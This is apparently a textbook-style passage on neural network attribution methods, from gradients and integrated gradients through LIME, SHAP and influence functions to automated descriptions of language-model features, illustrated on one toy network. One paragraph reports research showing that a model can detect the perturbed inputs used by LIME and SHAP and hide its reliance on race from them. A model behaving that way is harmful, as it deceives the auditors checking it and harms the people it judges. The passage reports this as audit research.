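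In the toy network (y = 2·h1 − h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3)), the gradient at (1, 1, 0), where y = 1, is (2, 1, 1). The score of 1 for x3 correctly describes the effect of small changes, since raising x3 by 0.1 would lower h2 and so raise y by 0.1. But x3 is 0, and someone asking what produced y = 1 probably does not want to know what would happen if x3 were larger.

Multiplying each gradient by the input's value deals with this. People who work with linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value in the same way, to see what the feature contributed. An input then counts as important if it is both present and influential. The scores at (1, 1, 0) become (2, 1, 0). These add up to 3, but y is 1, so they can't be shares of the output. A black pixel has a value of 0, so its score is 0 even if its darkness was the main evidence.

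Both methods measure only how the network behaves right around the input, where its output may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output depends only on x. Gradients in deep networks can also be very noisy. Samek and colleagues ran consecutive video frames of a weightlifter through the image classifier VGG-16 and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients from many slightly altered copies of the input.

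### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up gradients along a whole path instead of taking one at the end. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual input x, so with a black baseline the photograph gradually brightens. The score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

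where F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the path covered. An input is important if changing it from its baseline value to its actual value, while all the others change too, accounts for much of the change in the output.

In the first half of the toy network's path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), x1 + x2 is less than 1, so h1 is off and the gradient is (0, −1, 1). In the second half, h1 is on and the gradient is (2, 1, 1). The average gradient is (1, 0, 1), and multiplying it by the change in each input, (1, 1, 0), gives scores of (1, 0, 0).

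These scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between y at the input and y at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for every network whose gradients behave reasonably:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

At each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times the change in that input. Integrated gradients adds up these products separately for each input, so the totals together equal the output's whole change along the path.

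The score of 0 for x2 comes from two effects that cancel. Along the path, h1 rises from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to y. x1 and x2 share this equally because they play the same role in h1, so x2 gets a score of 1. But x2 also raises h2 from 0 to 1, which subtracts 1 from y. Setting x2 to 0 would switch off both hidden neurons and reduce y from 1 to 0, yet a heatmap would leave x2 dark, and a reader could easily conclude that the network ignored it.

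The baseline matters just as much as the path. For the same network and input, a white baseline of (1, 1, 1), where y = 2, gives scores of (0, 0, −1), because only x3 changes on the way to (1, 1, 0). These scores explain why y is 1 rather than 2, whereas the scores from the black baseline explain why it is 1 rather than 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output score is near zero, such as a black image, or all-zero word vectors for text. A low output score alone is not enough, because an adversarial example can also have one, and its peculiarities would then affect the explanation. But a black baseline always gives black pixels an attribution score of 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that switching from a zero baseline to the average input can reverse the sign of most attribution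 scores. They consider this an error only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones.

Sundararajan and colleagues based their method on principles because they could find no experiment that distinguished a network's mistakes from mistakes in the explanation. One principle, sensitivity, is that a feature must get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this in the flat example above. Another principle, implementation invariance, is that two networks with the same output on every input must get the same scores. They also argued that only a straight path always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

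In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These conditions are a good reason to prefer integrated gradients to arbitrary alternatives, but they do not show that the comparison is sensible, because most of the dimmed photographs along the path look unlike anything the network saw in training.

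The method is still useful for finding mistakes. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, it showed that the name "charles" had come to trigger the answer type "yes or no". A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the program needs more steps.

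### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again until it reaches the input. Samek and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, because what flows into a neuron must flow out again. There are several rules for dividing the shares. One of them, the γ-rule, is

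Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ)] · Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance (share) of neuron k, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, and wⱼₖ is the weight between them. The term w⁺ⱼₖ equals the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so a larger γ gives more of the relevance to neurons that raised k's activation. The sum in the denominator includes k's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs. The method traces the output back layer by layer, and an input is important if it supplied much of the activation that made up the output.

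With γ = 0, the toy calculation goes as follows:

- The output of 1 consists of 2 from h1 and −1 from h2, so these are their relevances.
- h1 is the sum of 1 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from its bias. Its relevance of 2 therefore splits into 2, 2 and −2.
- h2 gets all its activation from x2, which takes the full −1.

The inputs get (2, 1, 0), the same as gradient times input, and the bias gets the remaining −2. Samek and colleagues show that in ReLU networks without biases, gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero both give the same scores as this rule. The gap between the inputs' total of 3 and the toy network's output of 1 is therefore entirely due to the −1 inside h1. Using γ = 1 for the hidden neurons changes the input scores to about (1.33, 0.33, 0) and leaves −0.67 for the bias. As γ grows further, the input scores approach (1, 0, 0), which matches integrated gradients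 here but need not in other networks.

Researchers use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the γ-rule for early convolutional layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, uses the ε-rule for the final classification layer. The ε-rule adds a constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Every new type of layer needs its own rule. LRP also performed better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which has a less straightforward structure. But LRP is fast. Samek and colleagues used it to produce 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a version of integrated gradients that evaluated the network 25 times per image.

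Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can violate implementation invariance. They describe two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g always give equal outputs, and at the input (3, 1) both give 1. A version of LRP that gives no relevance to biases assigns the two inputs relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, because chance in training could determine which network someone gets.

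Whether it is a defect depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. The two networks reach their output by different steps, and an explanation of those steps could reasonably differ. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores because it depends only on how the output varies with the input. That weakens the claim that the method directly records the network's computation. Someone without the weights could in principle estimate the same scores by making tiny changes to the input, though this would take far more computation.

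### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trace the class score back only as far as the last convolutional layer. Channels there tend to respond to meaningful things such as object parts, and each still has a separate activation for every position in the image. The method first averages the gradient of the class score yᶜ over all Z positions in channel k, which gives the channel a weight. It then adds up the channels' activation maps Aᵏ using these weights:

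αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose an "ear" channel has a weight of 0.5 for the class "cat" and a "wheel" channel has a weight of −0.2. A position where the ear channel's activation is 4 and the wheel channel's is 0 scores 2. A position where the ear channel's activation is 0 and the wheel channel's is 5 scores −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The map marks a region as important if the channels that raise the class score are active there, and it does not show evidence against the class.

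For VGG-16, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, so it can locate a cat but can't show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. But the map depends strongly on the class, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found that the finer gradient-based heatmaps looked almost the same for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both.

The Grad-CAM paper multiplied its map by the output of guided backpropagation, a heatmap method that keeps only positive gradients during the backward pass. Online workers then looked at explanations for photographs with two labelled objects and chose which object each one explained. They were right 61 percent of the time with the combination and 44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. This is a clear improvement, but 61 percent is not an impressive score when there are only two objects to choose from.

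A better argument for Grad-CAM comes from a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but scored only 82 percent on the test set. The heatmaps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and 78 percent of the doctors in the training images were men, while 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent on a more balanced test set. This supports explaining single decisions more than it supports Ayyar and colleagues' argument for internal access. Covering the faces in the images might also have exposed the problem, and the researchers fixed it by changing the data rather than a particular layer.

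### Dividing an output among internal units

The same calculations can stop at a hidden layer. Conductance, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an extension of integrated gradients, counts only the part of each input's effect that passes through a chosen neuron h:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The scores of all the neurons in a layer again add up to the change in output. In the toy network, with the black baseline, h1 gets 2 and h2 gets −1, and LRP gives them the same scores. These scores show two strong opposing effects where the input heatmap showed only a 0 for x2.

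Access to the internals here provides information that a map of the pixels can't, though in a real network someone still has to find out what the units respond to. Samek and colleagues suggest stopping LRP at a chosen layer and adding up the relevance of all the neurons that represent one concept. Attribution graphs, which researchers use on language models, go further by tracing influence from unit to unit.

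### What the methods share

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy brings these methods, along with several black-box ones, into one framework. Most of them aim to write the output as a sum:

f(x) = f(x′) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

where φᵢ is the score of input i and x′ is a reference input. The methods differ in up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, how to alter the input, and the rule for passing relevance backwards. The reference, the path and the backward rule matter most for white-box methods. The other two matter mainly for black-box methods such as Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

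| Method | What the user fixes | Passes through the network | Networks it fits | Scores at (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Nothing | One forward, one backward | Any differentiable network | (2, 1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | Nothing, but zero serves as the reference | One forward, one backward | Any differentiable network | (2, 1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline and path | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Any differentiable network | (1, 0, 0) from black; (0, 0, −1) from white |
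| LRP | A backward rule for each layer | One forward, one backward | Layered networks with a rule for every layer type | (2, 1, 0) with γ = 0 |
| Grad-CAM | The layer to stop at | One forward, part of one backward | Convolutional networks | None, as the toy network has no positions |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the network only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. The toy scores support this, since all of them are correct calculations on the same network. But the framework fits some methods loosely. The scores of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM do not generally add up to the change in output, so "additive" describes the family's goal better than it describes every member. The taxonomy also does not determine which baseline suits a patient's question about a scan. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist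 so that researchers at least report their choices.

Users also have to decide which output to explain. Samek and colleagues give the example of a photograph containing a car and a locomotive. When they explained the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles contributed positively. When they explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive contributed negatively because it raised the score of a competing class.

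### Influence functions

All of these methods take the trained network as given. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead traces a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. A training example is important if training without it would have noticeably changed the prediction.

The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished network. The influence of a training example z on the loss (the error measure) at a test input t is

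I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The rightmost term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the network's weights, and it determines the direction in which training on z moves them. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. ∇L(t) converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the loss on t. The formula describes the effect of giving z slightly more weight in training. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z from a training set of n examples.

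We can check the estimate on a model whose only weight, θ, learns the average of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4, by minimizing (θ − z)²/2. H is then 1, and the estimated effect of removing the 9 is (4 − 9)/3, or about −1.7. Removing it actually changes the average by −2.5, to 1.5. The method gets the direction right but underestimates the size, because it treats removing a third of the data as a tiny adjustment. With thousands of examples, the gap would be negligible.

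The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of deep networks. Koh and Liang tested it on a convolutional network that had only 2,616 weights and had not finished training. The predicted changes still correlated at 0.86 with the changes after actual retraining. For AlexNet's 62 million weights, H would have nearly four quadrillion entries, so programs approximate the product with H⁻¹ without constructing the full matrix.

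Koh and Liang's hospital example shows that influence scores can reveal a problem in the training data that a model's weights do not. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from about 20,000 training records. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the model's 127 features had larger weights. But when they computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

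Influence functions can also reveal differences between models that make the same prediction. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly recognized a photograph of a fish. One relied on training images with similar pixels. The other, based on a deep network, had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of its most helpful training images were of dogs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) distinguishes this kind of explanation from a heatmap over the words or pixels of the input. Influence functions also require more access than a heatmap, because the investigator needs the training data as well as the weights.

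*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a more efficient approximation of H to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the influential training texts were related to the output in more abstract ways. But a text's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order, which was surprising because the models otherwise seemed to generalize well.

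Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, both of which better engineering might reduce. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a language model's weights does not reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, even a perfect calculation could pick out the wrong training texts.

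## Explaining one decision from inputs and outputs alone

Most people who face a model's decisions have neither its weights nor its training data, so they can't use white-box methods. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a trade secret. Guidotti and colleagues recount that ProPublica journalists still showed that, among people who did not reoffend, it rated black people as high risk twice as often as white people. They needed only the scores and a record of what the defendants later did.

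Black-box methods explain a single decision by changing the input and observing how the output changes. They need nothing from the model's owner except a way to submit inputs, but outsiders sometimes lack even that. For example, someone who has only a list of COMPAS scores can't find out what one defendant's score would have been at a different age.

### The case for ignoring the internals

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation method should work on every model, including future ones. Their method, LIME, explained neural networks and also random forests (large collections of decision trees), whose output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. A black-box method can also give its explanation in words even if the model works with lists of numbers that no person could read.

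A method that works on every model also lets people compare models. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6 percent) but lower on new web pages (57.3 percent against 69.0 percent). Explanations of single predictions showed that the first classifier did worse on the new pages because it relied on words from the posts' headers. One such word, "Posting", appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. After reading a few of these explanations, online workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier.

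The best argument for these methods is probably that they test behaviour directly. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) checked a white-box heatmap that highlighted a truck's rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Similarly, Zeiler and Fergus found that the channel with the strongest activation for a photograph of a car responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most.

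An investigator can also test a suspicion with new queries. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes a classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag on some of the horse photographs. Anyone who suspects this can paste the tag onto a photograph of a car and see whether the classifier's answer changes to "horse".

### Occlusion

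Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, scores each part p of the input by how far covering it lowers the output:

score(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

In the toy network, we can cover an input by setting it to 0. At (1, 1, 0), y is 1. Setting x1 to 0 lowers y by 2, to −1, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 1, to 0. Covering x3 changes nothing because it is already 0. The scores are therefore (2, 1, 0).

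The occlusion scores add up to 3 although y is only 1, because h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) needs both inputs. Deleting either one removes the whole contribution of h1, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion gives too little credit when two parts can substitute for each other. If either ear is enough for a classifier to recognize a dog, covering one ear changes nothing, so each ear scores 0. Ribeiro and colleagues found this problem with decision trees, where changing one feature at a time often had no effect on the prediction.

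### LIME

LIME deletes many parts at once, in random combinations, and then works out what each part contributed. For a photograph, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Submit each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
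5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, using at most K patches.

The fit minimizes

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's output on copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction and π(z) is the weight. The coefficients of g are the scores. In one photograph, the Inception network's top answer was "electric guitar" although the guitar was acoustic, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

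LIME's scores depend heavily on how it weights the copies, and nothing about the network determines which weighting is right. Suppose LIME tries all eight combinations of the toy network's inputs. With equal weights, the scores are (1, 0, 0), but the linear model predicts 0.5 for the original input, where y is 1. If every deletion halves a copy's weight, the scores are about (1.33, 0.33, 0). As the weights concentrate further on copies close to the original, the scores approach occlusion's (2, 1, 0).

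Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If the model is far from linear even near the input, no linear explanation will be accurate, although the error of the fit gives some indication of this. A list of superpixels also cannot explain a rule that does not concern patches, such as labeling sepia photographs "retro".

LIME can still help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the snow-dependent wolf classifier and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

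### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Here the players are the n input features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is what a feature adds, on average, when the features arrive in random order.

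With deletion again meaning zero, x3 never adds anything at (1, 1, 0), which leaves four values to calculate:

- v({}) = 0
- v({x1}) = 0
- v({x2}) = −1
- v({x1, x2}) = 1

If x1 arrives first, it adds 0 and x2 then adds 1. If x2 arrives first, it adds −1 and x1 then adds 2. The averages are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the scores are (1, 0, 0). Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives the same scores here, though the two methods can differ on other networks. As before, x2 scores 0 because two effects cancel.

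Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call Shapley values of a model's expected output SHAP values. They argue for them with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that write the output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties at once:

- The scores account for the whole output.
- A missing feature scores 0.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

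The formula's drawback is that it requires the output for every combination of features. Each feature can be present or absent, so n features form 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features require about a million evaluations, and the 49 squares of a 7 × 7 grid require about 563 trillion.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples some of the sets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with different weights. A set of k features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k)·k·(n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the model exactly at both. This rules out errors like LIME's prediction of 0.5 above. If every set is included, the fit gives the exact Shapley values.

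### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, skip the linear fit. Their program starts with a 7 × 7 grid and keeps each square with probability one half. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and uses it to darken the photograph. After thousands of such masks, it scores each pixel λ by

S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N·E[M])] · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ)·Mᵢ(λ)

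where I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image under mask i, N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average mask value. Apart from the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is simply the average output when the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used it to find out why a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map pointed to the one black sheep.

In the toy network, the average of y is 0.5 when x1 is present, 0 when x2 is present and 0 when x3 is present. An irrelevant input such as x3 gets a score equal to the model's average output over all the masks, which happens to be 0 here. Adding 5 to y would raise every score by 5, so only the differences between the scores are meaningful.

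### Searching for the smallest deletion

Fong and Vedaldi search for one good mask instead of averaging over many random ones. They look for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse, by minimizing

λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m))

Here m is a mask with a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, and Φ(x; m) is the image after the deletion. The first term penalizes large deletions and the second is the class score. They also describe a reverse search for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score. In the toy network, the first search deletes x1, which lowers y to −1, further than deleting both x1 and x2 would. The reverse search keeps x1 and x2.

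An unconstrained search soon finds masks that fool the network without hiding the object, such as one with fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi prevent this by using a coarse, smooth mask and shifting it slightly at random. Feature visualization similarly uses smoothness and small shifts to suppress noise.

In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score for that label more than blurring the jar of sauce did. The training photographs for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars, which would explain the difference.

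Their method explains a decision in terms of inputs and outputs alone, but their program uses gradients to find the explanation. Their implementation is therefore a white-box method, despite the "black boxes" in the title.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of $45,000". A rejected applicant may care more about this than about which facts counted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss these explanations as a way for people to understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. The model's owner can give such explanations without revealing how the model works.

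A program can look for an input x′ that minimizes

d(x, x′) + λ·(f(x′) − t)²

where d measures how much has changed, t is the desired output and λ sets how closely the output has to match it. Suppose an applicant with the toy input (1, 1, 0) needs y to be 1.5. x1 and x2 are already at their limit and lowering either one lowers y, so the only way is to raise x3 from 0 to 0.5.

The usefulness of the answer depends on the measure d. For images, the nearest input with a different label is usually an adversarial example, with changes too small for people to see. When the input describes a person, such as an applicant, the nearest input may be impossible for them to reach, since they can't become younger and may not be able to raise their income without changing jobs.

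### What the queries cost

Explaining a decision from inputs and outputs alone can take hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas a gradient heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass. Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion with a 64 × 64 square that moved 8 pixels at a time, which makes 441 queries for a 224 × 224 image if the square stays inside it. They gave LIME 1,000 queries per image. Their own method used 4,000 for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some of the maps were still noisy. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one Inception prediction took about 10 minutes.

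Kernel SHAP lets the user choose the number of queries, and more queries give a closer approximation. Fong and Vedaldi's search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The amount of computation in a counterfactual search varies. If the search has to estimate the gradient from queries, each step needs about one query per input feature, which is easy for a loan form but impractical for a photograph.

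Thousands of queries now take much less time because hardware has improved, and occlusion, LIME and RISE can run theirs in parallel. The number of queries matters more when a company charges for each one or sets a limit.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, and the model responds to the replacement as well. In the toy network, the output of −1 at (0, 1, 0) determines much of the explanation that both occlusion and Shapley values give. If x1 and x2 were always equal in the training data, that data contained nothing like (0, 1, 0), so the network was not trained to produce a sensible output there.

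Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* how serious this is for real classifiers. They blacked out small squares of photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each image missing, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the photograph. Even with a quarter missing, most of its predictions had little to do with the original image. When they ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, the explanations agreed with each other little more than random ones would.

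The error can also be consistently in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but labelled the scan "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. An attribution method would score those areas as evidence of a tumour.

A dishonest model owner can exploit the problem. *SHLIME* (2025) plotted real records from a COMPAS dataset together with LIME's altered copies, and the two groups were easy to tell apart. A model can therefore use race to decide about real people and switch to a harmless rule whenever a record looks artificial. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) built such models. Once the models detected altered records accurately enough, neither LIME nor SHAP listed race as the most important feature.

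Researchers have several remedies, each with a price:

- **Realistic replacements.** A program can fill the gap with plausible content, for example from an image generator. But the explanation then depends on what usually goes together in the data. Suppose the toy network's inputs are always (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0), equally often. Anyone who knows that x1 is 1 can then infer that x2 is 1 too, and the Shapley values become (0.25, 0.25, 0). x1 and x2 get equal credit although the network treats them differently.
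- **Retraining on masked images.** Jain and colleagues found that this largely cures ResNet-50, but it produces a different model from the one that made the decision.
- **Leaving the patches out.** A vision transformer can run without some of its patches. Jain and colleagues found that this mostly avoids the problem. However, it requires changing how the network runs, which a person with only query access can't do.
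- **Correcting the outputs.** Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and learn a linear adjustment of its class scores, so that the answers on masked inputs match those on the originals. This needs only the scores, and it often did as well as costlier remedies. But LIME or SHAP then explains the adjusted scores, and the adjustment also learns from masks that hid the real evidence, where a changed answer would have been correct.

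Sarpong and Commey's point about baselines applies here too. Asking how the output would change if part of an image were black is different from asking how it would change if that part were unknown, and a heatmap does not show which question was asked.

### Every answer for the toy network

All the calculations in this table concern the same three equations. All but the two feature visualizations explain the decision at (1, 1, 0), where y = 1.

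| Method | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization of h1 | Which input activates h1 most? | (1, 1, any x3) |
| Feature visualization of y | Which input makes y largest? | (1, 1, 1), where y = 2 |
| Gradient | How fast would y change if each input rose slightly? | (2, 1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | What would each input add if y had changed at its current rate all the way from zero? | (2, 1, 0) |
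| LRP with γ = 0 | How does the activation behind y divide among the inputs? | (2, 1, 0), and −2 for the bias |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | How much does each input change y as they all move together from 0? | (1, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | How much does each input change y as they all move together from 1? | (0, 0, −1) |
| Conductance, black baseline | How much of the change from 0 passes through each hidden neuron? | h1: 2, h2: −1 |
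| Occlusion | How far does y fall if one input becomes 0? | (2, 1, 0) |
| LIME | Which linear model best fits y when random inputs become 0? | From (1, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0), depending on the weights |
| Shapley values | How much does each input add, on average over all orders? | (1, 0, 0) |
| RISE | What is the average of y when this input is present? | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Smallest deletion | Which small deletion lowers y most? | x1 |
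| Counterfactual | What small change would raise y to 1.5? | x3 from 0 to 0.5 |

The ideal input for y has x3 = 1, yet all methods that measure change from zero give x3 no credit for this decision. Both results are right, because a high x3 would raise y by switching off h2, but x3 is 0 in this input and so did nothing to raise y. Anyone who used the feature visualization to explain the decision would wrongly conclude that x3 had helped. The Shapley values alone, however, don't show that raising x3 is the only way to increase y.

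## The same two questions asked of language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It writes by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Researchers can ask the same two questions about a language model as about an image classifier: what does this part of the network respond to, and why did the model give this answer?

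The techniques need some changes for language models because nobody can draw what a unit in one responds to. Gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it suits text badly because a point halfway between "cat" and "dog" corresponds to no word. Researchers therefore mostly collect real passages. They usually study features, which are the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a layer's activations.

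### Describing a feature in words

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that a single SAE can have millions of features. People can't read examples for all of them, so a second language model, the explainer, does it. A program runs a large collection of text through the model under study and records the passages that activate a feature most. The explainer then uses these passages to write a short description of the feature, such as "references to dogs".

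Another language model, the scorer, then tests the description on new text. In the original method, called simulation, the scorer receives only the description and the text and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a feature's activations on the five words "He took the dog home" are (0, 0, 0, 8, 0). With the description "dogs", the scorer might predict these same numbers, giving a correlation of 1. With "household life", it might predict (0, 0, 0, 8, 8), and the correlation would still be 0.61, although the description is much too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) observes that simulation tends to favour broad descriptions. Simulation also takes a lot of computation, because the scorer has to predict a number for every token.

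Two other tests need less compute and only require yes-or-no answers from the scorer. In detection, the scorer decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The usual score for both is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

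Puri and colleagues argue that no single test is enough, and use four:

- **Clarity:** can a language model that knows only the description write text that activates the feature?
- **Responsiveness:** do real passages that express the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't?
- **Purity:** do the strongest activations come only from the concept?
- **Faithfulness:** does changing the feature's activation make the model write about the concept?

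One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing.

They also examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The top 10% of descriptions by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average description, and worse purity. A description can therefore have a high simulation score even if its neuron also responds to several things the description leaves out.

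### What activates a feature, and what it does

Faithfulness concerns a feature's effects, which the passages that activate it may not reveal. In the toy network, x2 activates h2, but h2 lowers y. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a language model. One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and when it is active, the model becomes more likely to write about war. Someone who knows both facts can work out that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but a description based on only one fact would miss this.

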